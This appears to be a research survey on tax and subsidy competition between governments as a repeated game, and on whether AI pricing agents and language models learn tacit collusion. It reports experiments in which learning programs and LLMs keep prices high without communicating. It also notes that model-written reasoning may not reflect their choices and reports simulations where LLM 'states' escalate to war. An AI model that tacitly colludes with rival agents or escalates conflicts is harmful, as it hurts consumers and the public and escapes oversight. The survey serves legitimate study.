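Governments can hold back without an agreement more easily when they are identical. Catenaro and Vidal show that two countries cannot sustain a common tax rate if their sizes differ enough, however patient they are. A small country can attract a lot of capital relative to its size by undercutting a large one, so it loses less from tax competition and may even prefer it.

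If the larger country has twice the A of the smaller one and α is still 0.5, it attracts four times as much capital when their tax rates are equal. To sustain a common rate of 90 per cent, the larger country then needs a discount factor of only about 0.03, but the smaller one needs 0.82. If the larger country has three times the A, the smaller one collects more in open competition (0.219 a year) than at the common rate (0.201), so it will undercut no matter how much it cares about the future.

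Equal rates cause the problem in that last case. If the large country charged 90 per cent and the small one 80, both would collect more than under competition, and a discount factor of about 0.3 would be enough to sustain the arrangement. But governments that never discuss their rates may find it much harder to arrive at 90 and 80 than at a single common rate.

Cardarelli, Taugourdeau and Vidal (2002) found in *A Repeated Interactions Model of Tax Competition* that harmonized policies cannot last when regions are too unequal, and concluded that only a central authority could then impose them. Itaya, Okamura and Yamaguchi (2006) dispute this in *Asymmetric Tax Competition in a Repeated Game Setting*, objecting that the earlier model treats the return on capital as fixed, whereas a large region's taxes would change it.

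Governments in the 2006 model try to raise their residents' income, which includes earnings on capital invested in the other region. A region that exports capital benefits from a high return on it. High taxes in both regions lower that return, so the exporter, which may be the larger region, has the stronger reason to undercut the other's tax rate. A bigger gap between the capital exporter and importer makes coordination easier in the model, because competition between them wastes more. Restraint still fails if both regions have discount factors below 4/7, or about 0.57.

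*Implementing Partial Tax Harmonization in an Asymmetric Tax Competition Game* (Itaya, Okamura and Yamaguchi, 2015) models three countries that differ only in how much capital their residents own. The one in the middle usually has the strongest reason to undercut. If its residents own exactly the average amount, it neither imports nor exports capital under competition, so it gains nothing from a common rate, and coordination among all three is practically impossible.

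Which jurisdiction is most likely to undercut the others therefore depends on what officials want. If they want revenue, it is likely to be the small one. If they want higher incomes for residents, it may be a large exporter of capital or a middling country with little at stake. So an AI adviser could recommend undercutting if given one of these goals and holding back if given the other.

### When only some jurisdictions hold back

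Restraint need not include everyone. Itaya, Okamura and Yamaguchi (2010), in *Partial Tax Coordination in a Repeated Game Setting*, consider a group of identical regions that coordinate their taxes while the rest compete as usual. Their formula gives these thresholds when governments want revenue:

| Regions in the group | Regions in all | Lowest δ that sustains the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.19 |
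| 5 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.26 |

A larger group raises taxes further, so any one member gains more by undercutting. Having more regions outside the group, however, keeps taxes low, which reduces the gain from undercutting.

When five of ten regions coordinate, each member collects about 23 per cent more revenue than under full competition, while each outsider collects about 38 per cent more because capital moves to it from the group. A region might therefore want its neighbours to coordinate but decline to join them. The outsiders' gain also depends on what governments want. In the three-country model, where governments aim to raise residents' income, a group of two manipulates the return on capital in its own favour and leaves the third country worse off.

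In *Stability of Coalitional Equilibria within Repeated Tax Competition*, Brangewitz and Brockhoff (2012) model tax competition in which several groups of regions can exist at once and some of a group's members can leave together. They find that a region gains more by leaving alone than with others, and that coordination is easier to maintain when the other regions are already cooperating among themselves.

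These results apply better to tax rates than to individual plants. Investors can split capital among jurisdictions, so a group with higher taxes loses only some of it. A plant goes to one place. If two states cap their offers at 10 and a third that the firm likes equally offers 11, the third state wins the plant and the other two gain nothing from holding back. Tacit coordination over a plant therefore has to include every state with a serious chance of winning it, so the firm has good reason to add another site to its shortlist.

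### Is the punishment believable?

Grim-trigger strategies rely on a threat to compete forever, which would hurt the government that carries it out. After a year or two of low taxes, both governments would be better off returning to higher ones. If each expects the other to relent, the threat is less likely to deter either from cutting taxes in the first place.

Eggert and Itaya study a punishment that avoids this problem. In their model, two countries tax a multinational firm that can shift its reported profits to the country with the lower rate. A country that undercuts the coordinated rate must return to it for a fixed period while the other country undercuts. The injured country has no reason to forgive the offender immediately, because it earns more during the punishment. The offender must accept the punishment to restore coordination.

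Suppose two equal countries would each charge 10 per cent under competition and want to hold their rates at 20 per cent. They need a discount factor of at least 0.20 if punishment is permanent, and at least 0.25 if it lasts a single period and is followed by forgiveness. Eggert and Itaya find that forgiveness generally requires more patience, meaning a higher discount factor.

In the plant contest, longer punishments make it easier for the two states to keep holding back, because a state that forgives too quickly gives its rival a reason to try again. If the rival bids hard for only one plant and then goes back to stopping at 10, the states need a discount factor of about 0.98 to keep holding back. They need 0.61 if it bids hard for two plants, and 0.54 if it does so for three.

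Rules meant to limit competition can also weaken the punishment that deters it. Kiss (2012), in *Minimum taxes and repeated tax competition*, shows that an agreed minimum tax can lead to lower taxes. The minimum limits how far governments can cut taxes to punish a rival for undercutting them, which makes it harder to keep taxes above the minimum.

In the two-country example with α at 0.5, governments with a discount factor of 0.4 could hold their rates at 90 per cent. If a minimum tax of 80 per cent is introduced, competition can no longer push the rate down to two-thirds, so a government that undercuts faces a milder punishment. The discount factor needed to sustain 90 per cent rises from 0.33 to about 0.53. These governments can no longer sustain any common rate above the minimum, and both charge 80 per cent. A minimum tax still helps governments that would otherwise have competed down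 to two-thirds. Whether it raises or lowers taxes depends on whether the governments were already coordinating, which outsiders may not know.

Governments can also make undercutting more rewarding by policing profit shifting weakly, which is harder to see than a tax rate. Eggert and Itaya model countries that each choose how strictly to police it. The low-tax country does best by hardly policing it at all, since it receives the shifted profits. Even a small gap in rates then draws in a lot of profit, so in their model a tax haven has no reason to accept a common rate.

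### Many outcomes can last

Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in a repeated game. In the two-country example, governments with a discount factor of 0.4 and no minimum tax could sustain any common rate from about 67 to 94 per cent. Competing at 67 per cent every year is one of these outcomes. If each government expects the other to compete, neither gains by raising its rate alone, even if both are extremely patient.

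The theory thus narrows down which outcomes can last, but it does not predict which of them governments will reach. In the 2006 and 2015 models by Itaya and colleagues, even the coordinated tax rate is undetermined when every country takes part, because any common rate would allocate capital efficiently.

This makes it hard to tell from actual tax rates whether governments are coordinating. In an earlier version of their paper, Catenaro and Vidal noted that researchers had found little evidence of the race to the bottom that one-shot models predict, and suggested that tacit coordination might be the reason. The published version, *Implicit tax coordination under repeated policy interactions* (Catenaro and Vidal, 2006), describes the evidence for a race as "mixed", since some studies did find downward pressure on capital taxes in Europe. Eggert and Itaya, by contrast, see no extensive coordination,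 open or tacit, and consider whether governments are too impatient for it.

Both readings are guesses, because none of these papers measures how much weight a government puts on the future. The absence of visible retaliation doesn't settle the question either, because in these models a threat that works never has to be carried out. Retaliation could be absent because the threat of it keeps governments restrained, or because they are indifferent to what their neighbours do.

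Governments hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same and to punish any government that doesn't. People can form these expectations by talking, watching what rivals did last time or working through the incentives. In experiments, pricing programs have sometimes reached a similar result by trial and error alone. An AI adviser might affect how patient a government is or how quickly it responds to rivals, and so move it across one of the thresholds for sustaining restraint. But a government that could sustain restraint may still compete, so how its adviser learns or reasons about rivals matters as much as those thresholds.

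## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

Some pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to and without any contact with their rivals. The best-known demonstration, from 2020, used a simple form of trial-and-error learning called Q-learning. Researchers have since found that many other learning programs end up competing. Language models have kept prices high in some experiments and competed in others, depending largely on the information they receive. A high price in these experiments corresponds to a government offering a small subsidy or setting a high tax.

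### How a program learns by trial and error

A Q-learning program starts out knowing nothing about its market. It keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. Each entry estimates what the program will earn in the long run if it charges that price now and chooses well afterwards. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just tried:

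new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here δ is the discount factor, and α, the learning rate, is the weight on the latest experience.

Suppose both sellers charged a high price last round and the program's estimate for charging it again is 5. It charges the high price, earns 0.3, and reaches a situation in which its best estimate is 6. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the estimate for the high price rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6), or 5.15. If a price cut leads to a price war, the same calculation lowers the estimate for cutting, because the best estimate in the next situation is low. The program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without modeling its rival.

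Early estimates are unreliable, so the program also has to try prices that look bad. It usually starts by choosing prices at random and relies more on its table over time.

This method eventually finds the best policy for one program in a stable environment, under fairly mild conditions. That guarantee doesn't hold when two programs learn at the same time, because each faces a rival whose behaviour keeps changing, so researchers have to run the programs to see what happens.

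### The 2020 experiment

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers, each run by a Q-learning program. Each sold one product that cost 1 to make. Customers favoured the cheaper product, but not all of them switched to it, and some bought neither. The one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47, and the sellers' combined profit was highest at about 1.92. In each round, both programs chose at the same time from 15 prices, which ranged from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows, one for each possible pair of those prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it could choose next.

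The researchers measured the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − one-shot equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − one-shot equilibrium profit)

A gain of zero means that each seller earns what it would under ordinary competition (the one-shot equilibrium), which is about 0.22 a round in this market, and a gain of 100 per cent means that it earns what it would under monopoly, about 0.34. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how quickly the algorithms reduced their random choices, and the average gain was always between 70 and 90 per cent.

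High profits do not prove collusion, so the researchers also looked for punishment of price cuts. Once the programs had settled, they forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the short price war made the original cut unprofitable, typically costing the program that made it 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

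None of the programs learned a grim-trigger strategy, which punishes a single price cut with a permanent price war. While the programs were still experimenting, one of them was bound to cut its price by chance, and a permanent price war would have trapped both, so they learned to punish price cuts only temporarily.

The programs also competed when theory predicts they should. The profit gain was only 16 per cent with a discount factor of 0.35, and it was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish undercutting. Adding sellers reduced the gain from 85 per cent with two to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. A rival that entered and left at random was the most disruptive change, bringing the gain below 60 per cent and often making undercutting profitable.

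Differences between sellers hindered collusion less than one might expect. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the profit gain was still 71 per cent, and the less efficient seller got the larger share of it. Countries of unequal size may likewise need unequal tax rates to avoid undercutting each other, and these programs found uneven splits by trial and error.

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had sellers take turns setting prices, which is closer to how governments change their tax laws. With only a few prices to choose from, Q-learning programs often settled on a high price and punished price cuts. As the number of available prices grew, they more often fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Prices were still above the competitive level on average. If governments fell into such a cycle, an observer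 who saw only the years of gradual tax cuts would mistake it for a race to the bottom.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The most relevant evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) cites a 2020 draft, which found that pricing software had raised stations' average profit margins by 9 per cent since 2017. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more telling result from the published version: margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

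If the software only judged demand better, it should have helped a station whatever its rivals used. Margins rose only when every rival had also adopted the software, which suggests that the programs were affecting each other. But researchers cannot tell from margins what the programs had learned, or whether they punished price cuts. Deng and colleagues note that no direct evidence from real markets has proved that algorithms collude on their own.

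If the pattern carried over to governments, the first state to buy an AI adviser would see little change in the bidding. Any restraint would emerge only after its rivals had advisers too, so a pilot project in one state could miss the effect.

### Is it collusion or bad learning?

Critics of the Q-learning experiments argue that the high prices come from how researchers set up the programs. Deng and colleagues summarize several of these objections. Abada and colleagues blamed the 2020 result largely on too little exploration. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices depend heavily on how a program updates its estimates, and that programs may price more competitively if they take account of competitors' behaviour as they learn.

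The 10,000 combinations that Calvano and colleagues tried partly answer the first objection. The profit gain was at least 70 per cent in all of them and tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot. But every combination used the same basic learning method, so these results do not address the second objection.

A program might also keep its price high because it has not learned that undercutting pays. In a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs that chose how much to produce restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Programs cannot punish a rival under those conditions, so the restraint looks like a mistake. Calvano and colleagues checked for mistakes by working out each program's best reply to its rival. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing their best replies, and on average the programs earned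 only 0.2 per cent less than they could have.

Other programs keep prices high by mistake. A method called UCB (upper confidence bound) picks whichever option could still turn out to be the best, given how often it has tried each one. It uses no information about rivals. Klein describes work by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which two UCB programs end up testing the same prices at the same time when there is little random variation in demand, so neither gets data on what it would earn by charging less than the other.

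High prices that arise in this way require neither patience nor a threat of retaliation, so the discount-factor thresholds from repeated-game theory do not predict when such prices will appear. Two governments could end up with low subsidies for the same reason, but the low subsidies would end as soon as one government tried a higher offer on its own and won.

### How do the programs settle on one outcome?

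Many different prices can last in a repeated game, so rivals must come to expect the same one. Klein cites Kühn and Tadelis, as well as Schwalbe, who all argue from experiments with people that sellers realistically need to communicate to do this.

Q-learning programs learn to collude through repetition, and each pair arrives at its own pattern of prices. In the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, little more than a quarter of the pairs settled on the same constant price. The rest settled on unequal prices or cycled through several. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, and it recovered only after the programs had adapted to each other. If AI advisers to governments learned in this way, replacing one of them with a new version could undo years of restraint.

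With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take around eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. But Calvano and colleagues say that profits began to rise long before then, and that firms can train software in a simulated market before using it. Programs paired with new partners adapted in less than a tenth of the original time, but still needed thousands of rounds.

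### Newer learners mostly compete

Deng and colleagues found that more advanced pricing programs colluded less than simpler ones, the opposite of what many people expected when the 2020 experiment appeared. They compared Q-learning with two methods based on neural networks. DQN (deep Q-networks) replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network, while PPO (proximal policy optimization) directly adjusts how likely the program is to choose each price. In a market like the one from 2020, pairs of Q-learning programs had a profit gain of about 60 per cent, pairs of DQN programs about 10 per cent, and pairs of PPO programs close to zero. The newer programs also soon earned more than Q-learning programs that had finished training.

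In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran a larger contest in a harsher market, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. They ran every pairing of seven learning methods, including each method with itself, for 10 million rounds each. The seven included PPO and UCB but not the simple form of Q-learning. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. When two UCB programs were paired, prices ended most of the way up to the highest price allowed.

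This market has a single winner, as does the contest between governments for a plant. If the governments' advisers used standard learning methods, the governments would therefore most likely bid hard against each other. Because there are exceptions, a regulator would need to know which method each adviser used before assuming this.

### When a single low bid wins

*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) simulates auctions for public contracts, where coordination is especially hard. Each bidder bids either a fair price or an inflated one, and only the lowest bids can win, so an inflated bid earns money only if every bidder submits one. States that want to hold down their offers for a plant are in the same position, because a low offer can win only if every state makes one.

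The table gives the share of auctions in which every bidder asked for the inflated price. The first row gives the share expected if bidders chose at random.

| How bidders choose | 2 equal bidders | 2 unequal bidders | 5 equal bidders | 5 unequal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Deep Q-learning | 16% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| Multi-agent PPO | 10% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
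| Epsilon-greedy | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| UCB | 58% | 55% | 43% | 8% |

Every method except UCB produced less coordination than random choice would. This was true both of deep Q-learning and PPO, which had information about their rivals' past bids, and of Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, which learned only from their own earnings.

Sadoune and colleagues explain the UCB result much as Hansen, Misra and Pai do. UCB makes no random choices, so identical programs in identical positions do the same thing every time. A program that always moves with its rivals never collects data on the benefit of undercutting them. Coordination mostly disappeared with five unequal bidders.

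The simulation allows only two prices, so it cannot show partial restraint, which in theory is easiest to sustain. Real governments could stop at any offer between 10 and 100. But the result suggests that several rivals learning only by trial and error will rarely hold back when any one of them can take the whole prize.

### Language models as sellers

A language model's training text includes economics textbooks and business writing, so the model can use ideas about competition from the first round, without having to learn by trial and error that price wars are costly. Its goal comes from written instructions, which anyone in a government office could change.

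*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was an early paper showing that language models can set prices above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues report that the models in that study may have settled faster than trial-and-error programs do. The wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, but they stayed above the competitive level in every version tested, including when products differed in quality and when demand varied at random.

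In most of those experiments, the sellers were alike. Keppo and colleagues used sellers that differed in patience, information and other respects. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight model, in the same kind of market as the 2020 experiment. Each round, the model set a price after receiving its costs, its discount factor, its previous plan and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. Patient sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted ones had a factor of zero.

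The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Prices counted as settled once they had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above the competitive price of $1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | 159 | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 195 | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | $1.62 | 10% |
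| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | 151 | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | did not settle | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model and Q-learning program that is still learning | did not settle | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient models | 208 | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient models | 542 | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient models | did not settle | $1.51 | 3% |
| Larger and smaller patient models | 458 | $1.78 | 21% |

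Where prices did not settle, the table gives the lowest price in round 1,000.

If both sellers raise their price by 22 per cent, to $1.80, each earns about 0.33 a round and gets roughly nine-tenths of the possible profit gain. The Q-learning programs achieved a similar share in 2020, after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Even at $1.62, two sellers would get about half of the possible gain.

#### Differences between sellers

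In a typical run with unequal patience, the patient model kept its price at about $1.65 while the short-sighted one undercut it slightly, at about $1.60. This pattern can last in a market where some customers stay with the more expensive product. But if two states were competing for one plant, a patient state that behaved the same way would lose to the short-sighted one.

The outcome was different when only one model could see its rival's prices. The less-informed model settled at $1.60 and did not respond when the other tried a higher price. The better-informed model then cut its price to $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. Similarly, a government that knows little about its rivals' offers could be unable to join in mutual restraint, even if its officials would welcome it.

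A difference in size between the models had almost no effect on the final price, although the models took longer to reach it. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, kept its price steady early on, and the smaller one, with 14 billion, gradually moved towards that price. A gap in quality between governments' advisers may therefore not keep the governments competing. The same may not be true of differences between makers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) is one of the first papers on markets where different language models compete.

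#### More sellers

The results for three or more sellers need a correction. Keppo and colleagues compare all prices with $1.47, but that is the one-shot equilibrium for two sellers. Their demand formula implies a lower equilibrium with more sellers: about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were about 46 per cent above the corresponding equilibrium with three sellers, 23 per cent with four and 15 per cent with five.

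Coordination still weakened from three sellers to five, and five sellers never settled on a price. But they had not returned to full competition by round 1,000, as the 3 per cent in the table suggests. Three sellers did better than two. Their average price of $2.00 is exactly the price that maximizes their joint profit in this market, and they may have found it easier to converge on because it is a round number.

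#### Different models and instructions

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each condition five times. Differences in patience and information again lowered prices, but the outcomes were more extreme. Two patient models charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price each would earn about 0.24 a round, only slightly more than under competition.

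Two short-sighted copies of GPT-5-mini priced too low, charging about $1.05, almost at cost. Patient copies did much the same when told to avoid collusion. A competition authority would welcome such low prices, but an AI adviser that reacted this way would recommend that its government offer nearly everything a plant is worth.

Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by whether prices converge and how high they are, and do not claim to know how the models reach their decisions. The models often wrote about avoiding price wars, but a model's writing does not always reliably show how it chose a price. Some of the high prices could come from familiar business advice rather than an expectation that rivals would punish a price cut.

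Another experiment shows how much instructions can contribute to collusion. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each received a share in proportion to its bid, so if all of them cut their bids by the same proportion, they would get the same shares for less money. This is closer to subsidy bidding than most pricing experiments. If two bidders each value the whole resource at 2, each bids 0.5 in the one-shot equilibrium and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each gains 0.9.

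When Yao and colleagues told language models to consider only the current round, the models moved to the one-shot equilibrium. Other models had a ten-round goal and a prompt that explained why low bids would help everyone and told them to match low bids and punish high ones. These models lowered their bids together and approached the best joint outcome. Models with a multi-round goal but without this advice changed their bids slowly and cautiously. The results show that a language model can carry out a plan for tacit coordination, but they are much weaker evidence that it would come up with one.

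### What the model sees

The strongest evidence on why language models sometimes compete comes from Bichler and colleagues, who compared two ways of using a model to set prices, here called the full-record and summary set-ups. In the full-record set-up, the model receives a record of each recent round, including its rival's prices, and sets a new price every round. In the summary set-up, it receives a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices. It then assigns a probability to each possible price, and the software draws prices from those probabilities for the next 25 or 50 rounds.

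The researchers tested the full-record and summary set-ups in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices stayed high when both sellers used the full-record set-up, and customers kept only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. When both used the summary set-up, prices fell close to cost and customers kept 95 per cent. The full-record instructions also put more emphasis on profit, so this comparison alone cannot show which feature caused the difference.

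Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with less intense competition. Starting from the full-record set-up, they asked the model for odds instead of a single price, and prices stayed at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price rise, as did replacing the full record with a summary, and doing both lowered prices further. In the complete summary set-up, where the model acted only once every 50 rounds, prices rose by just 13 per cent of the possible amount. Results varied widely between runs, and each version was run only five times.

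Acting less often may also have helped lower prices, but the researchers changed it together with other features, so its separate effect is uncertain. The evidence about information is firmer, and it fits the notes that the models wrote as they played. When the models had the full record and could see the rival's prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they had only summaries and could not see those prices.

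Governments combine features of both set-ups. Tax laws are public, so a tax adviser could see every rival's rates going back decades, as in the full-record set-up. But most governments change their rates no more than once a year. A subsidy adviser would often know only what a firm chose to tell it about rival offers. On this evidence, advisers might be more likely to encourage restraint on tax rates than on subsidies for individual plants, although nobody has tested the comparison.

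Hiding a rival's prices from a model does not always restore competition. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a model that saw the full record with one that could not see its rival's prices. The better-informed model kept returning to a high price. The other learned from its own sales that it could also charge a high price if it stayed slightly below its rival, and it earned 71 per cent of the profits near the end. Both prices stayed well above cost for much of the run.

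A language model can also lead a much simpler rival to charge high prices. In another run, the rival followed a fixed rule, raising its price one step after a sale and lowering it one step after a round without one. The model began to match the rival's price in the third round. Because equal prices split the customers, both sellers then made sales every round, so the rival kept raising its price and the model kept following. In round 21, they reached the highest price allowed.

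Officials sometimes follow similar habits, such as offering less after winning a plant and more after losing one. The habit led two sellers to a high price, but that result depends on both sides winning when they tie. A plant goes to only one state, so the loser of each contest would raise its next offer, and the two states could keep bidding against each other.

### Governments have very few rounds to learn from

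In the contest between standard learning methods, algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. Pairs that could also calculate what every other price would have earned settled there within 10,000 rounds. Governments will never have that much experience. Slattery and Zidar examined 543 incentive packages that American states and localities together negotiated from 2002 to 2017, and a state that revises its corporate tax once a year gets ten rounds in a decade.

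A trial-and-error adviser would therefore have to learn almost everything in a simulation. Whether it then recommended restraint or hard bidding would depend on how its designers had modeled the rival governments. Calvano and colleagues' experiment with new partners suggests that even an adviser that had learned to coordinate in training would largely stop coordinating when it faced a real rival.

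Language models need far fewer rounds, but still more than most governments will have. Two patient models took an average of 195 rounds to meet Keppo and colleagues' test for settled prices, including the 100 rounds of stability that the test requires. In one typical run, a model opened at $5.00, more than twice the monopoly price, and the two sellers' prices took about 75 rounds to converge. A government might act on only its adviser's first few recommendations, well before the point at which prices settled in these experiments. Those recommendations would depend more on the model's training and instructions than on anything it had learned about the rival.

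## How does AI behave when it plays the part of a government?

AI plays a seller in the pricing experiments, but in other simulations it plays a government that sets taxes, bargains over tariffs, cuts emissions or goes to war. The outcomes range from almost constant conflict to almost constant cooperation, depending on the rules of the game, the model and the wording of its instructions. The simulation closest to real tax competition lacks the comparisons needed to show whether its governments were coordinating or racing to the bottom.

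### Learning governments that tax capital

In the tax simulation by Guo and colleagues, each country has one government and, in the standard set-up, 100 households that decide how much to work and save. The government taxes income, wealth and capital, and chooses how much to spend. It scores well when output is high and when income and wealth are evenly spread. It revises its policies every ten years, and a run lasts up to 300 years.

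Capital connects the countries. Each year, a country loses capital according to this rule, or gains it if the result is negative:

capital lost = φ × (its capital tax rate − the average rate) × its capital

The number φ measures how easily capital moves. When φ is at its highest value of 1, a country whose rate is one percentage point above the average loses 1 per cent of its capital a year.

The governments learn with a variant of PPO, a method that mostly led to competitive pricing in the pricing experiments. Training starts with φ at zero, so each government first learns how its own households respond to taxes. φ then rises in equal steps to 1 over 1,000 runs, so the governments gradually have to take one another into account. Each government sees what the others chose last time and gives its next ten-year decision about 95 per cent of the weight of its current one. That is patient enough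 to sustain much of the restraint that repeated-game theory allows.

Guo and colleagues report the capital tax as a normalized setting, not an actual rate. The setting averaged 16.9 with two governments and 23.1 with five. It generally kept rising as the number of governments grew, then fell in the largest simulation, which had 50.

If governments wanted revenue, this rule would instead push taxes down as the number of countries grew. With two countries, a government that cuts its rate also pulls down the average, so the gap that attracts capital widens less. With many, the same cut barely moves the average, so it attracts more capital. In the earlier example of two countries with 1,000 of capital each, rates stopped falling at 10 per cent. With five such countries they would stop at 6.25 per cent, and with 50 at about 5.1 per cent. A capital tax that rises with the number of competitors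 could therefore look like coordination.

The simulation cannot support that reading. Its governments pursue output and equality instead of revenue, and Guo and colleagues do not calculate the one-shot equilibrium for governments with those aims. They also do not force one government to cut its tax to see how the others respond, as Calvano and colleagues did with prices.

The printed equations also leave the capital tax out of the government's revenue. If the program follows them, a government that cuts this tax attracts capital without losing revenue. When every government charges the same rate, capital stays where it is, whether that rate is 5 per cent or 50. Governments would then gain nothing by keeping the tax high together, so a high rate would not be evidence of coordination, or a low rate evidence of a harmful race.

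### A climate game with a benchmark

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) describes a simulation with a benchmark. Four identical countries decide each year from 2016 to 2085 how much effort to put into cutting emissions. Each country pays for its own cuts, but all four share the benefit of less warming, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. A government is similarly tempted to undercut rivals that keep their taxes high.

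The researchers compared the countries' learned policies with a fixed policy in which all four make the same effort. With moderate climate damage, the fixed policy gives the countries a combined score of −87.12 (closer to zero is better). If one country does less while the others maintain their effort, that country gains 0.09 and each of the others loses 0.09.

Pairs of countries could also promise each other to cut methane emissions, and the researchers varied the penalty for breaking a promise:

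| Penalty | Combined score in three training runs | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | no penalty to trigger |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | none |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | none |

Without a penalty, the countries did worse than under equal effort, although they were very patient (a discount factor of 0.999) and could see one another's emissions. They did not learn to sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. A modest penalty was enough for them to do better than under equal effort. A high penalty discouraged them from promising much.

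In the test where one country does less, the other three follow a fixed policy and cannot respond, so the test measures the temptation to free-ride but not whether the trained countries would punish free-riding.

Another climate simulation, RICE-N, lets countries punish outsiders directly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), regions choose import tariffs as well as emissions cuts, and in one version they can form a club that puts tariffs on non-members in proportion to how far they fall short. Governments in the standard tax models can punish a rival only by cutting their own taxes.

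### Language models as rival states

In *LLM Economist* (2025) and *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model sets taxes for a single economy, so it has no rival government to undercut. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies rivalry between states, but in war. In each period, language models choose between attacking and doing nothing. A player does best by attacking a peaceful rival, second best when both stay peaceful, third best when both attack, and worst when it stays peaceful and is attacked. Any attack ends the game.

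Chupilkin ran 320 games, 80 in each of four versions, split equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In the baseline, two copies of the same model played for an unknown number of periods. The other three versions added a third player, a stated length of exactly ten periods, or the option to send public messages.

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first period | Players that attacked |
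|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 51 of 52 | 49% |
| Three players | 81% | 59 of 65 | 62% |
| Known end | 100% | 60 of 80 | 82.5% |
| Messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 26% |

Some of the increase with three players comes from simply having more players, since any one of them can start a war. But individual players also attacked more often, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of attackers.

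When the models knew which period would be the last, war was universal, even for Sonnet, which never went to war in the baseline. Many of the models reasoned backwards from the last period and concluded that they should attack at once. An official could create the same problem by accident, for instance by asking an adviser to plan only to the end of a governor's final term.

Telling the models that they would be able to communicate seems to have made them more peaceful, even before they read any messages. By Chupilkin's description, players could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards. Yet 51 baseline games ended in war in the first period, compared with 33 games with messages, and that difference accounts for nearly all of the reduction in war.

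Other trials of models as national strategists have also found escalation. In *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter listed by the research organization RAND, Mazarr (2026) ran scenarios in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves. Even models that recognized the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from only a few scenarios and models. Mazarr also expects AI strategists to trade dozens of moves a day. Legislatures would slow any such exchange over tax rates, but a development agency that can revise an offer without a vote could move much faster.

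Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports on simulated crises that often ended in nuclear strikes, and warns that the scenarios were too extreme to apply to the real world. The researchers described Claude as a "calculating hawk", but a Claude model was by far the most peaceful player in Chupilkin's games. The versions may differ, but a government could not safely choose an adviser based on how it behaved in one kind of game.

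### Bargaining over tariffs

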